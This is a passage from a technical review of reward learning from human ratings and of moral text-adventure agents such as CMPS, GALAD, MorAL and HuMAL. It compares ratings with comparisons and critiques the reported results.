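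Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how sensitive the method is to its settings. They used simulated raters, which labeled each segment by comparing its true reward with fixed thresholds. With the original formula, k = 1 gave the best average result in four of six combinations of task and number of classes, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This is odd because k = 1 gives the middle class in the example above a probability of only 0.36, as if the rater were nearly guessing, yet the simulated raters made no mistakes. So the value of k that best describes the rater need not train the best agent.

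Rose and colleagues also tried replacing z with −k times the squared distance from the return to the centre of the class. The two versions give the same probabilities when all classes are equally wide. When widths differ, only the original makes neighbouring classes equally likely at their shared boundary, because it favours wider classes by the amount needed. The replacement was nevertheless more stable when the researchers moved the simulated raters' thresholds.

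### Learning from order alone

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that the earlier loss pulls every segment in a class to the class's midpoint. A "neutral" class may contain segments that the rater found almost good and others that she found almost bad, and the loss pushes the model to score them all alike. If her values put every "neutral" segment slightly above the midpoint, a reward model that matched those values exactly would have a higher loss than one that moved all these segments to the midpoint. The outer classes are pulled to 0 and 1 rather than to their midpoints, but the objection still holds. White and colleagues themselves say that their method does not try to distinguish between segments with the same rating.

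The alternative that Kharyal and colleagues propose, R4, has no boundaries. It draws one segment at random from each class, predicts their returns and ranks these from lowest to highest, starting at 0. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating:

loss = average of (rank − rating)²

Suppose the three segments have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts returns of 3, 1 and 8. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67. If the model had ranked the "bad" segment highest and the "good" one lowest, with returns of 8, 3 and 1, the loss would be 2.67. Returns of 1, 3 and 8 give a loss of zero, as do returns of 1, 1.1 and 50.

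Ordinary ranks are awkward to train with. Lowering a return from 3 to 2.9 leaves the ranks unchanged, so the loss stays the same even though the change was an improvement. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as one return approaches another. It repeats the draw 64 times for each update, because a single draw provides little information about the whole set of ratings.

R4 comes with a proof that the reward functions minimising its loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. This result assumes mainly that the ratings are free of noise, so that every segment in a higher class has a higher return under the rater's own reward function than any segment in a lower class. It also assumes that the reward model can represent that function and that the soft ranks match the true ones, though it tolerates small errors in the ranks.

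This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because many functions put the classes in the right order. In the desk example, "bad" could be worth −1 or −3, and R4 allows both. Whether the agent searches or waits then depends on factors unrelated to the rater, such as the network's random starting values or R4's small penalty on large rewards.

Kharyal and colleagues also analyse ratings that contain errors. The best soft rank for a segment is then its average rating, so R4 still finds the right order as long as the average ratings are in the right order. But an average depends on the numbers assigned to the labels, so R4 does rely on equal spacing when ratings are noisy. For example, a segment that a rater would mark "bad" half the time and "good" half the time has an average of 1, the same as a segment that is always "neutral".

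To test R4 with people, Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight participants to rate clips of simulated robots. Participants could choose how many classes to use, extend the scale when a clip was worse than any they had seen, and skip unclear clips. The researchers collected 100 ratings from each person for each task and trained agents with both methods. The scores below come from the task's built-in reward, where higher is better.

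| Task | Participants | Mean score with R4 | Mean score with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: an arm moves to a target | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper: a one-legged robot hops forward | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.006), and R4 also learned faster. Participants rated the workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, though the first three did not get the questionnaire. The sample is small, and participants had instructions on what good movement looks like, including a rough order from worst to best. Some put only one clip in certain classes. R4 has to include that clip in every draw, so one careless rating in a rare class could seriously harm training.

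With simulated ratings, R4 was also clearly better in most tasks, but the two methods ended about level when the robot had four legs.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, keep the class probabilities and add a numerical target. They argue that cross-entropy treats the classes as unrelated, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This criticism is fair for cross-entropy in general but overstated here, because the class probabilities are computed from a return on an ordered scale, so a return further from the rated class adds more to the loss. In the three-class example, a segment rated "bad" adds 1.6 to the loss if its rescaled return is 0.5, and 6.8 if it is 1.

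For the numerical target, Wu and colleagues add up the rating over all the steps of the segment, multiply by 0.5, add 1 and take the logarithm. The program learns how much weight to give the classes and the numbers. In six simulated tasks with two to six classes, using both did better than using the classes alone. However, the logarithm fixes the distances between labels without any input from the rater. For a segment of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 3.26 and 3.93, so the gap between the first two ratings is almost five times the gap between the last two. No people took part in the tests, so it is unknown whether this spacing resembles anyone's judgement.

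### How many points should the scale have?

White and colleagues tested every number of classes from two to eight on Cheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. Three to seven classes trained better agents than two or eight. They suggest that with too many classes, a person can't give each one a clear meaning. But one of the researchers gave all the ratings, and each number of classes had only three runs, so this is more a reasonable guess than a finding. In their simulated tests, more classes helped one robot and hurt another.

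When participants in the R4 study could choose how many classes to use, they used between 4 and 12, with an average of about six. HuMAL's five-point scale is within the range that people find usable.

A scale with more points can also carry more information. A two-point rating carries at most 1 bit and a five-point rating at most 2.3 bits, which it reaches only if the rater uses all five points equally often. Most commands in a text adventure, such as "go north", have no moral significance. If 90% of a rater's labels are "neutral" and the rest are spread evenly over the other four points, each rating carries only about 0.7 bits on average. White and colleagues warn that very uneven classes can also harm the reward model. For moral ratings, which actions the rater sees may therefore matter more than whether the scale has five points or seven.

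Applying these results to moral ratings also calls for caution because the studies asked people to rate the movement of robots. One clip of a robot can always be a little faster or steadier than another, but moral judgements may not come in such fine steps. A person may be sure whether an act is forbidden, permitted or admirable but have no stable view on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 8.

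### Ratings against comparisons

People give ratings faster than comparisons. White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach a simulated robot for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. However, the rating scale had only two classes, "good" and "bad", so the study does not show how quickly people use a five-point scale. A comparison takes longer partly because it requires watching two clips. Participants watched about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating.

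Participants found ratings less demanding and less discouraging than comparisons, although they liked the two methods equally. The agents they trained with ratings did about as well as those they trained with comparisons in one task and better in another. Seven people took part in each of these tasks. In a third task, six people taught a robot to do a backflip, and both methods succeeded.

People may agree with each other more when they make comparisons than when they give ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both ways, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers evened out the numbers.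 The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, than for technique, so comparisons might suit moral judgements too.

But comparisons alone could not show whether a painting was good, or how a landscape compared with a portrait, because the experts compared paintings only within each type. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to rank the paintings, and ratings on which the experts agreed to set the scale. With these ratings as anchors, two ways of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.16 points, down from 0.28 without them.

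Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 pairs of chatbot answers and checked whether the answer with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two disagreed in 59% of cases. That sounds alarming, but most of the disagreements were ties in one format and not in the other:

| Outcome for a pair of answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
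| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The method itself produces many ties, because the researchers averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. The study also doesn't show people contradicting themselves, since thirteen people gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite it as if the same annotators had done both. People who made the same kind of judgement also disagreed a good deal. A fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, even though the scoring gave half credit when just one side called a tie.

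Bansal and colleagues have better evidence of self-contradiction from a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its ratings conflicted with its comparisons in 58% of 42,000 pairs of answers, though the two methods picked opposite winners in only 9%. Some of the conflict probably does come from the format of the judgement. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

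People's comparisons aren't perfectly stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". So when a rating and a comparison disagree, the comparison may be the one that's wrong.

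The format used for evaluation also affects how good the trained system seems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 chatbot answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. An evaluation that uses only comparisons could make ratings look worse than they are. The robot studies avoid this problem where they measure success by the task's own reward, but moral behaviour has no neutral measure of this kind.

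Developers can use ratings and comparisons together. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to a set of chatbot answers that already had ratings, tested the two kinds of reward model on this matched data, and then combined them.

### The case for measuring how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning judgements of how much better one result is than another, and that neither order nor win rates are enough. In their example, one chatbot corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the style of two harmless answers. Counting wins in pairwise comparisons gives the first chatbot one win and the second two, so the second looks better.

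The proof uses two developers who agree on which of two answers is better for every question, but one cares more about the first question and the other about the second. One chatbot gives the better answer only to the first question, and another gives it only to the second. The developers want different chatbots, but their comparisons of the answers are identical. An algorithm given only these comparisons must pick the same chatbot for both developers, so one developer gets the wrong chatbot. Collecting more comparisons of this kind does not help.

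Common training methods try to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it, so an answer chosen 95% of the time is assumed to be much better. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice matters more.

Researchers asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The participants reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. To make the amounts comparable across people, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

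In the most direct test, participants judged answers to three questions and also said which of two complete models they preferred. A method trained on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for a method trained on plain choices. The benefits were smaller in full chatbot training. With either method, the model favoured the better answer in about 51% of unseen pairs. When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount people would pay, the figures were 56.7% for the method trained on amounts and 52.8% for the one trained on choices. On Arena-Hard, which measures win rates against GPT-4, the scores were 5.9% and 3.8% respectively. The method trained on amounts did worse on style, as one would expect if it gave more weight to what people cared about more.

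The proof covers only comparisons between two answers to the same question, which don't require people to weigh one situation against another. A person could also compare across questions, by saying whether the medical correction matters more than the improvement in style. Choices between gambles can also show how far apart the ratings are. If a rater finds waiting as good as searching the desk with a 75% chance of success, then for her "bad" is three times as far below "neutral" as "good" is above it. Whitfill and Slocum suggest such choices for future work.

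This argument does not support treating five-point ratings as numbers. Whitfill and Slocum say that an ordinary Likert scale isn't cardinal, because a score of 5 does not mean five times as good as a score of 1. Ratings do let the agent compare actions from different scenes, which comparisons within a scene do not. If a rater marks a killing in one game "very wrong" and muddying a floor in another "slightly wrong", the agent learns that the killing is worse, but not how much worse, without anyone comparing the two.

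Money is also an awkward measure for moral acts. Many people would refuse to name a price for letting an agent kill someone, and dividing by a standard deviation cannot supply the missing answer. Direct questions about trade-offs, such as whether the agent should lie to prevent a theft, seem more promising. Answers to a few dozen of these could set the distances between the points of a scale, while quick ratings place each act on it. Some raters would still reject every trade-off that involves a killing. For them, the right target is a firm limit, which a designer can enforce by blocking the action instead of penalising it.

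## A complete system: five-point moral ratings in text adventure games

HuMAL uses a person's moral ratings mainly to block actions. Its more successful version does not change the game's reward. The agent can collect points with any command that its moral prior does not flag, and the ratings correct that prior. Most of HuMAL's parts come from earlier agents that had no rater and used a prior that stayed fixed during training.

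### Agents with a fixed moral prior

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used a prior trained on a children's comic strip, *Goofus & Gallant*. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence about them is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. The prior classified up to 90% of the strip's sentences correctly, and 83% and 85% of those in two other collections of text. The researchers tested it in three small text worlds, where the agent plays a child before a match, a superhero stopping a bank robbery or a post office clerk.

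The prior transferred unevenly to these worlds. Fifty people wrote descriptions of the available actions, and the prior gave each description one score for acceptable and one for unacceptable. On average, shooting the robbers scored 0.32 for acceptable and 0.29 for unacceptable, while walking south scored 0.28 and 0.37. The superhero's behaviour also depended on the wording. It strongly preferred acceptable actions with two of the three sets of descriptions, but with the other set, the prior rated some actions the wrong way round and the superhero mixed good behaviour with bad.

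Agents also differed in how they combined the prior with the game's reward. A variant of reward shaping multiplied the reward by the prior's score, while policy shaping used the score to re-rank the available actions. In the post office, helping a customer earns no reward and means the clerk misses the reward for one form. Agents with the multiplied reward almost never helped, because multiplying zero by any moral score still gives zero. The agent with re-ranked actions helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest score seen. In the superhero world, multiplying the reward worked better than re-ranking actions.

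Hendrycks and colleagues brought policy shaping to the Infocom games with CMPS, the version of CALM that uses a moral prior. If c is the context (the recent text of the game) and P(a) is the prior's estimate that command a is immoral, then:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − β · 1[P(a) > ξ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the estimate exceeds the threshold ξ, and 0 otherwise. With β = 10, as in the paper, a flag on "take all" lowers its Q-value from 2 to −8. The probability that the agent picks it over "go north" then drops from 73% to about one in 8,000. But if the prior flags every available command, all the Q-values fall by 10 and the agent chooses as if it had no prior.

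The threshold matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues dropped it and subtracted 10 times the estimate itself, immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and completion fell from 3.64% to 3.08%. Small errors in the estimates could explain this. If the prior gives two harmless commands estimates of 0.1 and 0.3, the subtraction changes the gap between their Q-values by 2, which can easily outweigh what the agent has learned about the game.

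Reward shaping applies the same penalty to the reward R instead:

R′(c, a) = R(c, a) − β · 1[P(a) > ξ]

Here the agent receives the penalty only after it commits the act, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5, so if a game awards three points for crushing a lizard, the agent still gains 2.5 points by doing it.

CMPS depends on a weak moral prior, which answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality. The prior's only input is the command, in the form "I take all.", so it gives the same answer whether the player is taking everything from a stranger's kitchen or ownerless treasure from a dungeon.

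Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, put the moral knowledge into the language model that proposes commands. For their agent, GALAD, they used Delphi, a much larger prior that had learned from 1.7 million moral judgements and could take the context into account. Consulting it at every move would have been too slow. They therefore ran it once over transcripts of other games, and trained a model a hundredth of its size to imitate the transcripts with this loss:

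loss = −λ [1 − P(bad | c, a)] log p(a | c)

Here p(a | c) is the probability that the small model proposes the command, and λ is a fixed scaling weight. If Delphi gives a 90% probability that a command is bad, the command counts a tenth as much as one that is certainly harmless. Ignoring severity, GALAD averaged 1.26 harmful acts, 15% fewer than the 1.48 for CMPS. It got 3.76% of the way through the games on average, against 3.39% for CMPS. The 25% figure in the paper's abstract matches the fall in harm per point of progress.

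When the researchers gave CMPS a language model trained on the same transcripts without this weighting, harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16. Skilled players of these games steal and fight, and a model that imitates them will propose the same actions.

*Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi et al.) keeps training the language model during play. Its agent, MorAL, stores its 50 best playthroughs and regularly retrains the language model on them, giving less weight to commands that the prior scores as immoral. It chooses commands by weighting the Q-network's probabilities at 86% and the language model's at 14%. Over 15 games, MorAL completed 5.83%, compared with 4.90% for CMPS, with slightly less immorality (2.11 compared with 2.23).

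Further tests in Shi's thesis separate these effects. An agent that imitated past successes without the moral weighting and chose actions by Q-values alone had higher completion than CALM (7.16% vs. 4.96%) but also higher immorality (3.62 vs. 3.35). Adding the weighting lowered immorality to 2.81, and then mixing in the language model's probabilities lowered it to 2.11, but each step also reduced completion somewhat.

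None of these agents can detect errors in its prior. In MorAL, those errors also spread to the language model, because the prior's scores are used to train it. Better general knowledge of morality would help only up to a point, since people disagree about which actions in these games are moral. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 scenes that the benchmark labels as morally significant, each with the 15 preceding turns. The workers agreed with the benchmark on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but they agreed on its target and severity as well only 24% of the time. Even a prior that matched the benchmark perfectly would therefore often disagree with people watching the agent.

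### How HuMAL works

Shi and colleagues keep the prior but let a person correct it. Training alternates between play and rating.

During play, a GPT-2 language model trained on transcripts of people playing text adventures proposes a list of commands based on the previous text, the last command and the current text. The agent lowers the Q-values of commands that the prior scores above the threshold, then chooses from the list as CMPS does. The Q-network learns by Q-learning from stored moves, with moves that earned points replayed more often than the rest.

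Suppose the prior's estimate for "take all" in the kitchen is high enough to raise a question but too low to block the command. The agent takes the food and water, earns its points, and finishes with a good score.

HuMAL keeps the best playthroughs in a separate store. It ranks them by score and puts the shorter one first when scores are equal, which removes wasted moves. New playthroughs periodically replace old ones of the same quality. At intervals, HuMAL uses the prior to find the morally relevant moments in the store, so the rater never sees an act that the prior misses. She rates each moment from −2 to +2. HuMAL records which moments she has rated so that she doesn't rate them again, and it requests ratings less often as the best playthroughs grow more alike.

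She gives "take all" a −2. HuMAL then retrains both the prior and the language model on her ratings, and the agent returns to the game. If the retraining raised the prior's estimate above the threshold, the agent will almost always leave the lunch on the table.

How far this correction reaches depends on whether the prior uses the context or only the command. In the formula for policy shaping, the prior's estimate depends only on the command, but Shi describes its training examples as pairs of a context and a command. Without the context, blocking "take all" in the kitchen also stops the agent from collecting treasure in the dungeon, whereas a prior that uses both can be taught by the rater to block the command only in the kitchen.

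### What becomes of the five points

The two models use the ratings differently, and neither uses the whole scale.

The prior learns from good/bad labels with a binary cross-entropy loss. If it estimates a 0.3 probability that "take all" is bad, the loss is 1.20 when the rater objects and 0.36 when she approves. Training on her objection raises the estimate by the same amount whether she chose −1 or −2, because both ratings are labeled bad.

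The language model's loss resembles GALAD's, with a weight k from the rating in place of the prior's estimate:

loss = −α k log p(a | c)

α = η (1 − 0.05 i)

Here η is a constant and i counts the rounds of retraining, so by the tenth round each rating has half of its initial influence. The weight k is 1 for neutral and positive ratings. For a negative rating v on a scale from −ν to ν, it is (ν − |v|) / ν. On the five-point scale, ν is 2:

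| Rating | Label for the prior | Weight in the language model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| +2, very right | Good | 1 |
| +1, right | Good | 1 |
| 0, neutral | Presumably good | 1 |
| −1, wrong | Bad | 0.5 |
| −2, very wrong | Bad | 0 |

No weight is negative, so no rating directly teaches the language model to avoid a command. Training on a "wrong" act still makes the model more likely to propose it, but only half as strongly as training on an acceptable one. Training on a "very wrong" act has no effect. If the model proposed "take all" 30% of the time before that rating, it will keep doing so unless it learns to prefer another command in that kitchen. To discourage the act, a designer could add a penalty such as −log(1 − p), which grows with the command's probability p.

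Shi keeps some bad examples on the grounds that discarding them all would leave too little to learn from and make the proposals worse. This makes sense for a model that suggests playable commands. "Take all", for example, is good English, the game accepts it, and the agent will need it elsewhere. But keeping these examples leaves the prior to block nearly all the bad actions, and the language model will keep suggesting any that the prior misses.

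The upper half of the scale has no effect. Returning a stolen purse counts the same as walking north, so the agent can learn to avoid harm but not to do good. If neutral ratings count as good for the prior, a three-point scale of "acceptable", "wrong" and "very wrong" would train the same agent. An ordered logit model could have used all five points without more work from the rater.

Losing severity in the prior could do more damage. If the prior flags both a lie and a killing and the agent has no other choice, the agent will choose between them based on the game's points. Total immorality can hide differences in severity, as Hendrycks and colleagues found when they replaced the prior in CMPS with a model that estimates how pleasant a situation is. The total rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the part from acts of the highest severity fell from 0.054 to 0.040. A rater who cares mostly about killing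 might prefer the modified agent despite its higher total.

### Results with a simulated rater

In the main experiment, Shi trained the agent on ten of the Infocom games, from five starting points in each, for 40,000 steps with at most 100 commands per episode. The benchmark's own labels for acts that affect others replaced human ratings. Their severities run from 1 to 3, so the scale had seven points rather than five. Acts of severity 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in the language model's loss. Only a smaller test, with four human raters, used the five-point scale.

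| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CMPS, fixed prior | 1.75 | 6.10 |
| HuMAL with policy shaping | 1.01 | 6.75 |
| HuMAL, retraining only the prior | 0.98 | 5.90 |
| HuMAL, retraining only the language model | 1.63 | 7.03 |
| CMPS with the true labels | 0.20 | 5.97 |

HuMAL cut the immorality score by 42% compared with CMPS. The thesis text gives 73%, the result of dividing the 0.74 drop by the new score instead of the old one. The same error produces the 64% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for CMPS.

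The moral gain looks solid, because immorality fell in all ten games. The gain in progress looks much less solid, because about three quarters of it comes from one game, Zork III, where completion rose from 11.26% to 16.33%. Across the other nine games, average completion rose only from 5.52% to 5.69%, and completion fell slightly in three of them. The table in the thesis also doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

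The comparison favours HuMAL in two ways. First, HuMAL is scored with the same labels it was trained on, in the same games, whereas CMPS was not trained on those labels. This is a fair test of whether the agent learns a rater's standard, but it does not show that the agent would behave better in a game nobody had rated. Second, the CMPS figures match, game by game, those that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 for agents trained for only 15,000 steps. HuMAL's extra training probably doesn't explain its progress, though, because the version that retrained only the prior got no further than CMPS.

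CMPS with the true labels shows how an agent performs when it has the correct label for every command. HuMAL closed a little under half of the gap in immorality between ordinary CMPS and this agent. It also made more progress than CMPS with the true labels, partly because it still took some immoral actions. In Zork I, for example, the agent has to steal a lantern to reach the next part of the map. CMPS with the true labels completed 2.57% of that game, while HuMAL completed 6.64% with an immorality score of 1.88.

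Behaving immorally does not generally help an agent win these games, however. Ammanabrolu and colleagues reversed GALAD's weighting so that the language model favoured commands that Delphi judged bad. Harm rose from 1.26 to 2.20, and completion fell slightly, from 3.76% to 3.49%. Morals and progress seem to conflict at particular points, such as the theft of the lantern, where a rater would have to decide whether stealing is acceptable.

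All these agents stay close to the start of the games. The language models that Phan and colleagues tested get much further in the same games, although with five times as many steps and a different measure of progress. HuMAL's results therefore provide little evidence about the moral choices that come later in a long, successful playthrough.

### What each part contributes

Two partial versions of HuMAL show the effect of each component. Retraining only the prior lowered immorality by 44% and slightly reduced progress. Retraining only the language model raised completion from 6.10% to 7.03% and hardly changed immorality. With both retrained, the agent kept nearly all of the reduction in immorality and about two thirds of the gain in progress.

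So the ratings reduce immorality almost entirely through the good/bad labels. Once the prior has been trained on those labels, retraining the language model as well raises immorality slightly, from 0.98 to 1.01. The experiment has no version that imitates the best playthroughs with equal weights, so it can't show whether the weights of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 help. MorAL's results suggest that they might, since moral weighting cut immorality there from 3.62 to 2.81, but that agent had no filter to catch bad proposals afterwards.

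Several of these studies also compared policy shaping with reward shaping. The rows below use different games and measures, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful:

| Agent | Policy shaping: immorality | Policy shaping: completion (%) | Reward shaping: immorality | Reward shaping: completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, fixed prior | 1.90 | 3.64 | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| CALM, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 1.26 | 3.64 |
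| GALAD with added shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| HuMAL | 1.01 | 6.75 | 1.30 | 6.63 |

Policy shaping led to less harm than reward penalties every time. The difference is largest with the true labels, where an agent that can refuse harmful actions does far better than one that only loses a little reward for them. GALAD did best without either kind of shaping (1.26 and 3.76%), and Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that it is easier to teach an agent beforehand which commands to avoid. But they used a smaller version of Delphi for the added shaping. HuMAL's results suggest that a filter is useful when its judgements come from someone who has seen the game.

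### Counting an action's later effects

One advantage of reward shaping, in principle, is that the penalty becomes part of the reward and so lowers the Q-values of earlier moves that led to the bad act. Policy shaping penalises only the command the agent is considering, and Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, object that this is short-sighted.

Suppose the agent can lie to a guard and then walk out freely, or tell the truth and then have to injure two people to escape. The filter blocks the lie, which leaves the agent with only violent ways out. If each wrong carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the lie has a total penalty of 1. Telling the truth has no immediate penalty, but the injuries add 0.9 and 0.81 over the next two steps, for a total of 1.71.

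Li and colleagues train a second network, M, to predict this total. It works like a Q-value for harm. If z is the immediate cost of an action, the target for M is:

z + γ M(s′, a′)

The policy then trades expected reward against expected harm. A number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily harm counts, and it adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α [M − d])

Here d is the amount of harm the designer will tolerate and α is the step size. λ rises when predicted harm exceeds d, which makes the agent more cautious, and falls when predicted harm is below d, which lets the agent pursue more points. The agent can therefore accept a small wrong that prevents larger ones, which CMPS with a penalty of 10 almost never does.

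In tests on a few of the Infocom games, with three runs each, the constraint clearly reduced immorality compared with the same agent without it. The constrained agent made somewhat less progress in Zork I and Witness, but not in Suspect. The researchers also tried 5 and 10 both as the starting value of λ and as the fixed penalty in CMPS with the true labels, and the choice affected the results less for λ. They do not present this as a direct comparison of the methods. A further refinement, tuning the step size α during training, helped in some games and settings but not in others.

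The experiments do not show how often a small wrong prevented a larger one. Ordinary caution could also lower immorality, and the reported scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The method also needs a harm score for every action. Li and colleagues took these scores from the benchmark's labels, which they reduced to 0 for moral and 1 for immoral. This loses fairly little for a filter that mostly blocks single acts, but it can reverse the right choice for an agent that adds up harm over time, because one killing scores 1 and two lies in a row score 1.9.

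A rater could supply the missing harm scores. HuMAL's retrained prior could score every action for Li and colleagues' harm network, so a limited number of ratings would cover a whole game. The prior would have to predict how bad each action is, and someone would first have to decide how far apart the points on the rating scale are.

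## Learning from few ratings

Shi tested HuMAL with four human raters on one game, Zork I. On average, each rater labelled 1,048 actions, in 17 rounds of about 62, while the agent trained for 40,000 steps. White and colleagues' participants gave 14 ratings a minute, a pace at which 1,048 ratings would take about 75 minutes. HuMAL's raters probably needed longer, because they had to read a scene and rate the action on a five-point scale, while White and colleagues' participants only rated short clips as good or bad.

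HuMAL used 1,048 ratings for 40,000 steps, about 38 times fewer than rating every step would require, which is less than two orders of magnitude. The agent played eight copies of the game in parallel, so if each copy ran for 40,000 steps, the agent made 320,000 moves and HuMAL used about 305 times fewer ratings, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Shi claims a larger reduction, of several orders of magnitude, over methods that ask for a rating at every step. Rating every step is also an easy method to beat. Most commands raise no moral question, and because an episode lasts at most 100 commands, the agent started the game at least 400 times and kept returning to the same opening rooms.

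Shi tested only one number of ratings. A more useful test would reduce the number until the agent's behaviour got worse. The number of ratings is also a poor measure of effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67,264 human labels on the steps of agents that operate a computer, which took more than 5,000 hours to collect. Labellers averaged at most about 13 labels an hour because they had to follow each run, which could last hundreds of steps.

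An agent can learn more from a fixed number of ratings if its designers ask about the most informative cases, reuse old ratings, and apply each rating to similar actions.

### Asking about uncertain cases

A reward model learns little from a rating it already predicts. To find ratings it can't predict, a program can train several models on the same ratings, with different random starting values, and ask the person to rate the actions for which the models' predictions differ most. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces this method, query by committee, to Seung and colleagues in 1992.

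Suppose four models estimate how acceptable two commands are. For "take all" in the kitchen they give 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and for "go north" they give 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The averages are close, but the models disagree more about "take all" (a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.05), so the program requests a rating for that command. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces the computation needed by attaching several small scoring networks to one fixed language model and retraining only the small networks. *AERO* (2026) also uses this kind of disagreement to choose what to send to the labeller.

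*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a program that chooses individual actions to be rated. It extends Advise, which treats ratings as votes. After each episode, the program uses the votes so far and the agent's Q-values to estimate how likely each action was to be the best one available. It treats a Q-value as more certain the more often the agent has tried the action. After 100 tries, the uncertainty is a tenth of what it was after one. The program then requests ratings only for the actions whose estimates are least certain. With simulated raters, agents learned faster in most tasks.

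This measure would work badly for moral ratings. An agent that has stolen the lunch a hundred times can reliably estimate how many points the theft earns, so the program would be unlikely to request a rating for it, even if nobody had ever given one. A designer would have to measure the uncertainty of the moral prior instead.

It is also unclear how much careful selection of questions helps when real people answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated answers in its main experiments, then repeated the comparison with crowdsourced preferences. With the crowdsourced preferences, no method did better with selected questions than with random ones. One possible reason is that models can disagree about a case because people do, and one more answer doesn't resolve that disagreement. This would be less of a problem with a single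 rater whose views are steady. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, which may be poor early in training, when there are few ratings.

Kharyal and colleagues use a simpler scheme in R4. The program keeps the 50 latest playthroughs and sorts them by predicted return. It takes a third of its samples from the top 30% and the rest from the other 70%, which is almost the same as choosing at random. The next step favours good behaviour more strongly. The program cuts a segment from each sampled playthrough, choosing the segment with the highest predicted return half the time and a random segment otherwise.

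R4 also collects ratings more often early in training, before the reward model's random starting values can mislead the agent. Nearly all early behaviour is bad, so in the simulated tests the first 40 ratings used a scale with extra classes at the low end, which the program later merged. However, in two of three simulated tasks, R4 did about as well without the sampling scheme and the early schedule, and the schedule did not help the rival methods.

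### Reusing ratings

HuMAL stores every rating and reuses it in later rounds. R4 reuses ratings by applying them to past moves. Its agent learns from a memory of these moves, each stored with the reward it had at the time. If a new rating changes the reward model, those rewards are out of date, and the agent could keep learning that taking the lunch earns a high reward. R4 therefore recalculates every stored reward after each update, so 10 new ratings can change what the agent learns from many thousands of old moves. HuMAL with policy shaping doesn't need this step, because its ratings never enter the reward.

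Reusing old ratings works only while they remain valid. HuMAL collects at most one rating for each moment, so a rater who changes her mind cannot correct her earlier rating.

### Generalising from similar actions

If a household robot steals candy and its owner objects, the robot should also become less likely to steal money. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether an agent generalizes better from one action to another when its judgments of which actions are similar match people's.

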